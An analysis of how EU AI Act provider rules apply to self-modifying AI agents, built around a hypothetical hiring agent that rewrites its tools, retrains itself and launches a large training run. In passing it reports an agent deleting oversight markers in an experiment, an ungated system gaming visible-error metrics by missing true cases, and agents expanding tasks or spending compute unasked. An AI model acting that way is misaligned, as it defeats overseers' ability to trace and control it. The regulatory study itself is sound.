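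In another version, the vendor lets the assistant plan and use outside tools, and the company connects it to its internal systems. The assistant might then start doing work that contributes to a high-risk purpose, even though no one deployed it for that. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it, but does not propose a division. Schnurr also points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare the new one with.

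The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would remove part of this problem. If a vendor presents its system as suitable for all sorts of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote that use. The vendor of a "do anything" office agent would therefore have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and could not claim that the hiring purpose had emerged later.

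According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor could not avoid the rules just by having one part of an agent collect CVs, another summarise them and another book the interviews. The draft addresses whether a system is high-risk, but not who is responsible for an agent that changes itself.

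In the remaining case, the vendor described its office assistant narrowly and excluded hiring clearly and consistently, but the assistant began ranking applicants anyway. The vendor did not intend that use, and C did not choose it. B remains the hiring agent's provider if no one else takes over that role, but the office assistant never had a provider with high-risk duties. The Act may then leave those duties with nobody, at least until someone at C notices the rankings and decides to keep using them.

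### Many small changes and drift that nobody can trace

Nightly retraining could also change the agent a great deal without changing it noticeably on any single night. Suppose B's assessment found that the agent shortlists 20 per cent of applicants over fifty, and each night of training lowers this by 0.02 percentage points. After 365 nights the rate is 12.7 per cent. Comparing the latest version with B's assessment would show that the rate had fallen by more than a third, which would be easy to miss if each version were compared only with the previous one.

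Article 3(23) gives some support to the second comparison because it refers to the initial conformity assessment and the purpose that B assessed. But it also uses the singular "a change", and it is unclear whether 365 small changes can count as one. Schnurr proposes a periodic check on whether a series of updates, none of them substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification. Schnurr presents this as an option for the Commission's AI Office, to be weighed against the extra compliance burden. The proposal is notable because it would add work for companies like the CERRE members that contributed.

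A periodic check would catch slow drift but miss quick changes. The paper reviewer built with Hyperagents became far more lenient and then corrected itself within a single night. If the hiring agent did the same between two yearly checks, it could look normal at both. A better trigger might be the size of the change, measured by continuously comparing the agent's results with B's original test results. That would require access to C's data, which B may not have.

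Even a successful check may not show who is responsible. By the time the total change becomes substantial, B may have sent out three updates, C may have changed the shortlist cut-off twice, and the agent may have retrained itself two hundred times. None of these changes was a substantial modification on its own. If no third party made a substantial modification, B is still the provider under the reasoning above, though C could reasonably be responsible if its settings account for most of the total change.

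A change to one AI system can also affect others that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and passes the score to other systems, which use it to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the others were validated on the old scores and may now perform worse. No single system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed. C could have the same problem if it fed the hiring agent's scores into another company's software for setting starting salaries.

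Nannini and colleagues ask where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins when an agent's behaviour drifts during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. On this reading, if B sells an agent without a reliable way to record what it changes, the agent fails the requirements on the day of sale, before any question of transfer arises and while B is unquestionably the provider.

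The effect of this conclusion depends on what counts as traceable. A log of every edit would make changes to the hiring agent's prompts and tools fairly easy to follow. It would be less useful for retraining, because knowing which data went in does not explain why the agent's rankings changed. The agent also has to be unable to change the log, since an agent deleted the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

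The paper also finds that the technical standards European standards bodies were drafting in early 2026 do not cover memory that builds up over many sessions until the agent operates outside what its provider assessed, or agents that connect to tools outside their original catalogue. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is normally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. For these risks, B could not rely on that presumption and would have to show compliance itself. Nannini and colleagues add that Article 25 may apply at several layers at once when different companies supply the model, the agent software and the configuration, so each company has to check whether it has become a provider.

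### Tests in older product law

The AI Act's idea of substantial modification comes from older product rules, which offer some help in deciding what counts. Schnurr compares the Act with the Blue Guide (the Commission's general guide to EU product rules), the Cyber Resilience Act (which covers the security of products with digital elements) and the Machinery Regulation.

| Text | When a later change is substantial | Status |
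|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide (2022) | It alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way the risk assessment did not foresee, the hazard changes or the risk rises, and someone supplies the product or puts it into service | Guidance only |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the essential security requirements, or modifies the purpose the manufacturer assessed | Binding; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
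| Machinery Regulation | Similar to the Blue Guide, with a focus on new hazards or greater risks that need new protective measures | Binding; applies from January 2027 |
| AI Act | The initial assessment did not foresee it, and it affects compliance or modifies the assessed purpose | Binding; dates below |

The main difference is that the Blue Guide requires the hazard to change or the risk to rise, while the AI Act requires only that a change "affects" compliance, which could include a change for the better. A night of retraining that made the hiring agent's rankings fairer would probably not be a substantial modification under the Blue Guide, but it might be under the AI Act. The Blue Guide also does not require anyone to repeat tests on parts that the modification did not affect. If the same applied to the hiring agent, B could retest only the promotion module. But retraining changes the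 weights that everything else depends on, so it is hard to say which parts it leaves unaffected.

The Blue Guide's supply condition is hard to apply to self-modification, because when the hiring agent changes itself on C's computers, nobody supplies the new version to anyone. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification has no such condition, so an edit can be substantial even if no new supply takes place.

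The Cyber Resilience Act may be the most useful model because its definition has the same structure as the AI Act's and the Commission has already explained it. Draft guidance on that law called for checking whether a software update brings new threats, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. The final version came out in July 2026, and it contains 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance deals with security, so it cannot show how much bias is too much in a hiring agent, but its method of comparing each update with the original risk assessment would still apply.

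Machinery law comes closest to mentioning self-modification. Schnurr points out that the Machinery Regulation's list of safety components includes some with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Since July 2026, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. As Schnurr presents them, none of these tests settles who is responsible when a product changes itself.

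### When the duties begin, and what guidance exists

The high-risk duties apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If B lawfully sells even one copy of its agent before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. But if the design changes significantly after that date, the provider must comply in full.

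This concession is hard to apply to an agent that redesigns itself. If C's copy rewrites its tools on 3 December 2027, its design may have changed significantly within a day of the deadline. The amending regulation does not require that a person make the change, and its recital puts the resulting duty on "the provider", which fits the view that B remains responsible when no one else made a modification. The regulation also does not specify whether one customer's altered copy ends the concession for that copy alone or for the whole product line. B would have a good reason to sell an agent that cannot change itself, or at least to switch off self-modification before the deadline.

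B will also need technical standards, and most of them are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development.

Guidance on the central question is missing too. The European Commission has promised separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, which would cover Article 25. Its page on Article 25 showed neither on 23 November 2026, and neither appears to have come out since. The amending regulation requires guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline for them, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law. There is reason to expect delays, since the classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 and only a draft had appeared by May (Bollard,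 King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

The draft repeats Article 25(1) in a single paragraph and leaves the details to the value-chain guidelines, which will not be binding either. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court is unlikely to hear a case about a self-changing hiring agent until some time after the duties begin.

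## A credit agent allowed to change only within limits set in advance

A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing changes before release. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 43*), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the changed system stays with the same customer. For high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, however, a change to the system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The provider then keeps that role and does not have to repeat the assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the July 2026 amendments replaced only paragraph 3 of the article, so this rule remains in force.

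*Provider vs. Deployer Under the EU AI Act*, from the lawyer's newsletter AI Law Decoded, describes how a bank's legal role can depend on the vendor's assessment of a credit-scoring system the bank buys. The system is designed to be trained on each customer's own data, and the bank trains it on five years of loans. If the vendor's assessment specified the kind of data, examined how retraining affects performance and set limits, the bank probably remains a deployer. If only the vendor's sales team mentioned retraining, the same training is a substantial modification and makes the bank the provider.

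When an agent changes itself, planning has a different benefit, which is that planned edits do not require a new assessment. Firm B probably remains the hiring agent's provider whether or not it planned the agent's edits.

### Whether rewriting a scaffold counts as learning

The Act does not define "continue to learn". Schnurr gives the example of online learning from user interactions or from feedback from the system's environment, which would cover nightly retraining. It is less clear whether an agent is learning when it rewrites its own prompts and tools.

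The wording somewhat supports the view that it does. The exception applies to AI systems, not only to models, and a scaffold is part of the system. An agent that edits its instructions after reviewing its mistakes has also learned something in the ordinary sense. But writing a new program looks more like software development, and the drafters may well have been thinking of models whose weights shift as new data arrives.

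Whether rewriting a scaffold counts as learning may matter less than it seems. If a court decided that it does not, B could still rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes foreseen or planned changes even in systems that never learn.

### How broad a description can be

AI Law Decoded asks whether a provider could cover every change with a sentence such as "this system may be customised", and who would have to prove that the vendor foresaw a particular change. Schnurr thinks changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create new risks. The EU's coordination group for medical devices has come closest to an official answer. According to OpenRegulatory's summary of its guidance, *MDCG 2025-6*, the provider must have clearly specified the changes in the original documentation and assessed them at the start.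 A blanket sentence would not meet this requirement, but the summary does not specify how much detail is enough.

One reasonable test is whether the description rules anything out, and whether the provider examined what it leaves open. "The agent may improve its tools" rules out almost nothing, and B could not have tested every tool the agent might write. If the description instead lets the agent set the weight given to work experience anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, most settings are ruled out, and B can test both ends and several points between them.

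B has a reason to write its description broadly, because nobody outside the company has to approve it before release. Under Article 43, providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An authority might not read B's description until something has gone wrong.

### What the credit agent may edit

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, by Ravil Akhtyamov of the Digital Economy Lab, shows what a narrow description could look like. It describes a group of agents that check clients and draft credit decisions using small named units, such as a check on who ultimately owns a company. The system may edit a unit's instructions, how the unit calls tools, and how the units fit together.

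The model's weights stay frozen. Akhtyamov argues that nobody can break a weight update down into named changes for a supervisor to review, while a reviewer can read an edit to the scaffold line by line and reverse it.

Proposals come from two procedures. The first adjusts one setting or clause of a unit. If it goes three cycles without an accepted fix for the same kind of error, the second tries replacing the whole unit with another from a fixed library. Every proposal must pass the same gate, which replays stored cases and applies two conditions:

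1. The change must reduce the kind of error that prompted it by more than chance would explain. The lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction has to be above zero.
2. Of the cases the agent already gets right, no more than 0.5 per cent may turn wrong.

The gate records its decision in a log before a change goes live. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. All 540 logs from the experiments passed a check for such breaks.

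Under the limits in the experiments, the ownership check could include or ignore each of five types of alert, it came in two versions, and its threshold moved in steps of five percentage points. If thresholds run from 5 to 100 per cent, there are 2^5 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 possible configurations. A provider could test all of them before release, so a change from one to another would be about as pre-determined as a change can be.

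### The changes that the gate accepted and rejected

Akhtyamov tested the gate on simulated compliance alerts, not on credit scores. At first, the correct answer was to flag a case if the alert was of a relevant type and the ownership stake was at least 25 per cent. Partway through each run of 23,000 alerts, the regulator's reading of the rule changed in one of three ways:

- The ownership threshold rose.
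- Some types of alert stopped counting.
- The check had to use the effective stake along a chain of companies. Someone who owns half of a firm that owns 40 per cent of another has an effective stake of 20 per cent, which is below the threshold even though each holding alone is above it.

Each change caused the old agent to flag too many cases. Akhtyamov tested each change at three levels of severity, with ten runs at each level, for a total of 90 runs per version of the system.

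| | Normal gate | Gate using the old rule | No gate, only a check for fewer visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 8,490 | 5,353 |
| Accepted | 144 | 0 | 550 |
| Rejected, no clear improvement | 5,640 | 8,490 | 4,803 |
| Rejected, too many right answers turned wrong | 1,665 | 0 | Not tested |
| Accepted changes that increased errors | 0 | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of true cases missed | 0 | 0 | 49 |

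The version without a gate did badly because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of the cleared ones, so they saw its false alarms but not most of the cases it missed. The system reduced the errors they saw by flagging fewer cases. In one group of runs, it matched the ideal false-alarm rate of 2.0 per cent but missed 79.7 per cent of the cases it should have flagged. A hiring agent could go wrong in a similar way, because a retailer sees how its new staff perform but rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

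One rejected proposal shows why the gate needs both conditions. It would have made the agent ignore alerts based on formal designations. Among 4,561 cases that needed no flag, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points, which easily met the first condition. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 right answers (12.9 per cent) wrong, so the gate rejected it.

The middle column shows how much the system depended on people. When the gate still tested answers against the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly the correct fix. Someone therefore had to write the new rule as code and relabel the old cases before the agent could adapt. Although the agent found its own edits, a person defined what counted as a right answer. An authority could identify that person, or at least the employer, without working out who "made" each edit.

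The normal gate was sometimes too strict. In the most severe runs involving effective stakes, it blocked the correct replacement in five out of ten. Raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 1 per cent allowed the correct replacement in all ten, and no harmful change got through.

The experiments used no language model. The agent was a fixed rule with 2 per cent random error, the proposals came from a search through listed edits, and the library already contained the right replacement. The results therefore show that the gate can choose well from a short list, but not that it would still choose well if a model were writing its own instructions and code. The absence of harmful changes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the audit cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule as the cases the gate had used.

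The simulation included no characteristics such as age or sex, so it did not test fairness. No supervisor has reviewed the design. If another company hosts the model, that company can update it while the scaffold and its log stay the same.

### What a fixed envelope guarantees

Lu gives a mathematical account of self-modification within fixed limits. An admission test decides which versions of an agent may run, and the versions it lets through make up the "envelope". The result concerns every task that at least one of those versions could handle:

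E = { x : there exist h and c such that A(x, h, c) holds and x ∈ F(h, c) }

Here x is a task, c is a version of the agent, h is the history behind it, and A is the admission test. F(h, c) is the set of tasks for which some solution could pass that version's checker, given the support that version is allowed.

Lu proves that verifying membership in E is no more complex in kind than verifying what a single version can handle. The proof works by submitting the version and its history along with the proposed solution, so that one fixed procedure checks all three. If every admitted version accepts only correct solutions, so does the envelope.

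This is the mathematical counterpart of assessing a range of changes once, before release. It also helps with the problem of small changes that add up, because if a provider has properly assessed every version in the envelope, no sequence of permitted edits can lead to an unassessed one.

The hard part is showing that every admitted version is sound. Lu assumes they all are, and points out that checking the form of an edit does not prove it. The result doesn't show that the agent will improve, or how likely it is to find a better version. A later version may also do things the released one could not, while staying within the limits. If the agent can rewrite the admission test itself, the guarantee no longer applies and someone has to describe the limits again.

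Repeated testing is a separate problem. Lu also shows that the chance of accepting at least one bad change is no greater than the sum of the chances for each test. The credit agent's first condition would, in theory, let a useless change through about 2.5 per cent of the time, and each run had about 83 proposals. The sum is therefore more than 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Keeping it below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.06 per cent per test. The second condition gives extra protection, but a provider that tests thousands of edits against the same old cases should expect some useless ones to pass by luck.

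### Change plans for American medical devices

American bank regulators left agentic AI out of the guidance on model risk that they revised in April 2026, so the closest American precedent comes from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and slides from the FDA list the three parts a plan should have:

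- a description of the modifications
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them
- an impact assessment.

Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the listed updates without a new marketing application for each one, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain. The maker must follow the plan exactly. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

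The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those people make, so a plan could in principle let a device learn without a person approving each update. There is little public evidence that any authorised device does this. An agent that decides for itself what to change would fit such a plan poorly, because the plan has to describe the modifications in advance.

The biggest difference from the EU's rules for hiring tools is that the FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale, whereas B would approve its own plan. Even in Europe, a plan that satisfies medical device law does not automatically satisfy the AI Act because, as OpenRegulatory explains, the Act treats substantial modification as a separate concept.

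### Which of the hiring agent's changes B could have planned

Nightly retraining (change 3) fits the wording of Article 43(4) best. B's documentation could specify the kind of data, the computing used each night, the tests that new weights must pass, and the results that would return the agent to older weights. To catch slow drift, those tests would have to use B's original results as the baseline. If the agent shortlisted fewer and fewer applicants over fifty, as in the earlier example, a floor of 18 per cent would stop the retraining after about 100 nights. But nightly retraining is also the change that Akhtyamov's design forbids, so the kind of learning that best fits the legal exception may be the hardest to review.

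B could have planned only part of change 1, in which the agent rewrites its prompts and tools. B could let the agent choose among prompts and tools that B had tested, or adjust settings within fixed ranges. If the agent can write any code, B cannot list the possible results and has to rely on a gate.

The credit agent's gate would leave gaps if B used it for hiring. With 6,696 right answers, a tolerance of 0.5 per cent lets one change turn 33 of them wrong, and all 33 could concern applicants over fifty. The gate also compares each change with the current version, so the allowance resets every time. Ten accepted changes could together turn almost 5 per cent of the original right answers wrong, even if each one improved something else. B would need separate limits on how the agent treats different groups, and a way to decide which answers are right, since no written rule identifies the best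 applicant.

The promotion module (change 2) is the hardest to cover in a plan. B could have covered it by including promotion in the intended purpose from the start and testing the agent on staff records. General permission to write tools would not be enough, because Article 43(4) refers to changes to a system "and its performance" and does not mention changes to its purpose.

Preventing this change would be easier for B than planning for it. B could limit the agent's access on C's network to job applications.

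## An agent that retrains its own model under the EU's general-purpose AI rules

When the hiring agent retrains itself, it changes firm A's model as well as firm B's system. The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties for hiring tools begin. The Act does not specify when someone who alters another company's model becomes the provider of the result. The main source on this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025 and formally adopted in November. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

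Firm A is clearly a provider. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act also presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm of the kind the most advanced models could cause. A's model took 9×10^25 FLOP, nine times that threshold, so A has the extra duties that come with such models. Providers of smaller models can skip some paperwork if they publish the weights under an open licence, but A cannot.

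### The one-third test

A downstream modifier is a party that alters a general-purpose model without being its provider or acting on the provider's behalf. The Commission considers that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

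Some modifiers cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it either. The Commission gives them two fallback thresholds:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

These are normally the lowest thresholds for models in each class, so not knowing the original figure can make a modifier more likely to become a provider, but hardly ever less likely.

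The Commission chose a proportion to treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a model ten times the size takes about ten times as much compute to train on the same data. The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), had instead used fixed thresholds of about 3×10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3×10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties.

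A drawback of the proportional test is that the larger the original model, the more training somebody can add without becoming a provider. The hiring agent's reinforcement learning run (change 4) uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP. A company that trained a new model from scratch with that much compute would presumably have a systemic-risk model, but as a modification of A's model, the run falls well short of the one-third threshold.

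### Training by firm A, or on its behalf

The one-third test does not apply to A itself, because if A trains its model further, the result is legally still the same model, however much training A adds. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and includes any later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider", before or after release. The Commission's reason is that providers merge, compress and distil their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

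A still has to keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. But A's retraining, however extensive, doesn't create a new model that needs its own documents and assessment. The consultation draft would have presumed, for the systemic-risk duties, that a company had created a new model once its modifications to its own model passed about 3×10^24 FLOP. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the draft with the final version and confirms that the final version keeps the compute threshold only for downstream parties. If A's own agents retrained A's model in A's data centre every night, A would remain the provider.

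The Commission does not define "on behalf of". In ordinary usage, someone acts on a company's behalf when the company has asked for the work and gets the result. The hiring agent runs on computers that retailer C rents, and A did not ask for the retraining, may not know about it, and never receives the new weights. Holding A responsible because it gave the model whatever tendency it has to improve itself would also make A responsible for every copy that anyone downloads.

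Different facts could change the answer. If the agent sent its new weights back to A every night and A merged them into its next release, the training would look much more like work done for A. If A kept the weights on its own servers and let customers' agents fine-tune them through an API (an interface for sending requests to another company's software), A might even count as the one modifying the model. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, with fine-tuning through an API as its example.

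C controls the weights of the retrained hiring agent, since it has the only copy and can delete it. B wrote the software that starts the training. C's control over the weights favours treating it as the modifier, although the Commission proposed that factor for distinguishing the original provider from a downstream party, not for choosing between two downstream parties. B keeps its high-risk duties if nobody else made the change, but it was never the model's provider. If neither B nor C made the modification, A remains the model's only provider.

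A provider has to place a model on the market. The Commission counts internal use as doing so if it affects the rights of people in the Union, and deciding who gets an interview very likely does, so C probably meets this condition even though it does not sell the retrained model to anyone. C could more plausibly object that the Act's definition of a provider also requires the model to go out under the provider's own name or trademark.

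### The hiring agent's training runs

The threshold is a third of 9×10^25 FLOP, or 3×10^25 FLOP. The table compares the agent's changes with that threshold and with the fallback for a systemic-risk model, assuming for now that each figure includes all the compute that counts.

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 3×10^25 | Share of the 3.3×10^24 fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts and tools; promotion module | 0 | 0% | 0% |
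| One night of fine-tuning | 10^21 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| A year of nightly fine-tuning | 3.65×10^23 | 1.2% | 11% |
| One reinforcement learning run | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | 360% |

Nightly fine-tuning would take about 82 years to reach a third of A's compute, or about nine years to reach the fallback. It could take much less time if the original model were smaller. If A's model had been below the systemic-risk line and C could not find out or estimate its compute, the lower fallback would apply and the agent would pass it on the 34th night.

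All this assumes that the compute from each night's training is added together, which the Commission has not settled. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. The best argument for adding is that each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, so the changes build on one another. Without adding, a company could also stay below the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. But a modifier that updates its model every night for decades has arguably made thousands of separate modifications that are each too small to be significant.

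The Commission expects the original provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP to track the model's cumulative compute throughout its lifecycle and to notify the Commission if the total will pass that threshold. A model that started at 9.9×10^24 FLOP and trained itself with 10^21 FLOP a night on its provider's computers would reach the threshold in 100 nights. It is not entirely certain that training after deployment counts, because recital 111 of the Act describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment".

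### What firm C can find out

If C knows or can estimate A's original figure, the reinforcement learning run does not make C a provider under the one-third test, because it is only 13 per cent of that figure. Otherwise the fallback threshold applies, and the run is 3.6 times that threshold.

C may be able to make an estimate. For large language models of the standard "dense" type, in which every parameter is used for every piece of text, the Commission accepts the approximation

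C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute (not the retailer), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters. If A's model has 500 billion of them and A trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 5×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 9×10^25 FLOP.

The number of tokens is harder to find, because A may not publish it, but the retailer doesn't need an exact figure. If the original training used at least 3.6×10^25 FLOP, the run stays below a third of that compute. For a model of this size, that means at least 12 trillion tokens, so a statement in A's technical report that the training used "more than 15 trillion tokens" would be enough. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in estimates of training compute, and C's estimate could be too high by much more than that without changing the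 result.

A has to record its training compute, but not for C. The European Commission's *General FAQ* places computing resources in the documentation that A keeps for the authorities. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers matters such as its intended tasks, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. So A could turn a customer into the provider of a systemic-risk model just by not disclosing a figure it has already recorded. Publishing the figure would solve the problem for everyone who uses the model.

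It is also unclear whether a company "can" estimate a model's training compute when its own software could make the estimate for it. The Commission has not addressed this. A shoe retailer might reasonably say that it cannot estimate the compute used to train a language model. But its hiring agent, which has just planned and carried out a $17 million training run, presumably could, since the estimate only requires multiplying three numbers.

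### Whether generating the training data counts

The answer for the large run could also depend on which compute counts as training. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For models with systemic risk, such as A's, it counts the cumulative compute, which includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (data that a model produces for training) unless that data is publicly accessible. This applies even to data that is discarded, so if a model generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

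This matters because in reinforcement learning a model typically makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The guidelines do not explicitly mention such attempts, but they look like privately generated training data. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Suppose that the 1.2×10^25 FLOP covers only the parameter updates, and that the agent generated ten tokens for every one it trained on, as in the Commission's example. Generation would add 4×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 5.2×10^25. That is well over a third of A's compute, so C would be a provider even if it knew the original figure exactly. The run would reach the one-third threshold at 4.5 tokens generated per token trained on.

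The same definition excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, so C could in principle bring the total back down to 1.2×10^25 by posting the agent's training data online. But the data includes job applicants' details, so publishing it would probably cause C worse legal problems.

Two of the Commission's other exclusions also fit self-modifying agents poorly. One covers "purely diagnostic" computing, such as evaluations. But in a self-improving loop, test results determine which version is kept, so the tests help to improve the model. The other covers compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. On a literal reading, this exclusion would not apply if an agent ran the experiments and applied the lessons itself. The agent's research would then count towards its training compute, while the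 same experiments run by a human team would not.

### What a new provider would owe

A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document its changes but not the original model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

A's model has systemic risk, and when a modifier becomes the provider of a modified version, the Commission presumes that version has systemic risk too. C would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, known as adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the weights and the computers they run on. The Commission counts it as a serious incident if a model copies its own weights out of its provider's control. Under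 the consultation draft, a modifier in this position would need a new risk assessment of the whole modified model, not just of its own changes.

The notification is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Recital 112 of the Act justifies this deadline on the grounds that training takes considerable planning, so providers know in advance how much compute they will use. But a provider may not know in advance if an agent starts the training run itself. On 10,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier, the large run would last about 35 days and pass the fallback threshold on the tenth day. C's deadline would fall around day 24, while the model was still training, and C might not learn of the run until it was billed for the compute.

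If C did become a provider and neglected these duties, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million. A retailer with a turnover of €200 million could in theory be fined 7.5 per cent of its turnover.

If C does not become a provider, the retrained model has no provider of its own. A's duties cover what A does to the model and what others do to it on A's behalf. But the Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the systemic risk. This may imply that A should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, A's risk assessment should consider that customers or their agents might add as much as 3×10^25 FLOP of training. The Commission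 does not draw that conclusion in its guidelines.

### Changes that use no training compute

When the hiring agent rewrites its prompts and tools, it uses computing power to think and write code, but it updates no parameters. Such a change uses no training compute, even if the agent becomes far more capable, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

The compute figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether a change to the model significantly changes its capabilities, and a new scaffold does not meet that test because it leaves the model unchanged. The Commission does recognise that tools can affect capabilities. When a provider argues that its model lacks the capabilities associated with systemic risk, the guidelines strongly advise it to supply any other information that may bear on them, including the expected use of tools. But the guidelines include no equivalent step for tools that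 someone adds later.

Only the rules for systems can therefore cover a rewritten scaffold. Those rules work reasonably well for the hiring agent, because hiring is a high-risk use. But if an agent outside the high-risk categories, such as a general coding assistant, rewrote its own scaffold, neither set of rules would give anyone new provider duties.

### Compute plus a review of consequences

*The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a test that would catch some of these cases. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, wrote it in response to the consultation draft, before the final guidelines came out.

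One proposal would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a review called consequence scanning, in which the modifier works through how a change could affect everyone concerned. The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A modifier would become a provider if it passed the threshold or the review showed major new risks. A significant change in any relevant risk would bring the ordinary model duties, while only a change in systemic risk would bring the heavier ones.

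Their main reason is that compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes widely and unexpectedly. Other modifications involve no training compute. Hacker and Holweg compare a system that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive with one that retrieves them from a nuclear oversight agency. The second could reveal dangerous information.

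Applied to the hiring agent, their test would give different results from the Commission's for some changes:

- Rewriting prompts and tools would usually not make anyone a model provider. They treat customised chatbots in the same way, and consider that one built to evaluate CVs belongs under the high-risk rules for systems.
- Nightly fine-tuning could make the modifier a provider from the first night if the hiring data were skewed. One of their examples is a small amount of fine-tuning on skewed demographic data, which could lead to discrimination in housing or car insurance.
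- The reinforcement learning run would probably count as substantial, although their discussion covers only reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. They would treat the modifier as a new provider unless testing showed that the risks had stayed the same.

The proposal fits what is known about fine-tuning better than compute alone, but it has weaknesses. Emergent misalignment is unexpected by definition, so a review of foreseeable consequences could well miss it. Catching it requires proper testing of the changed model, which is the burden that Hacker and Holweg wanted to spare smaller companies. The proposal also discourages modifiers from looking carefully for major risks, since finding one makes them providers. And an agent that retrains every night would need 365 reviews a year. The reviews would soon become a formality if C's staff did them, and if the agent did them, it would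 be judging its own changes.

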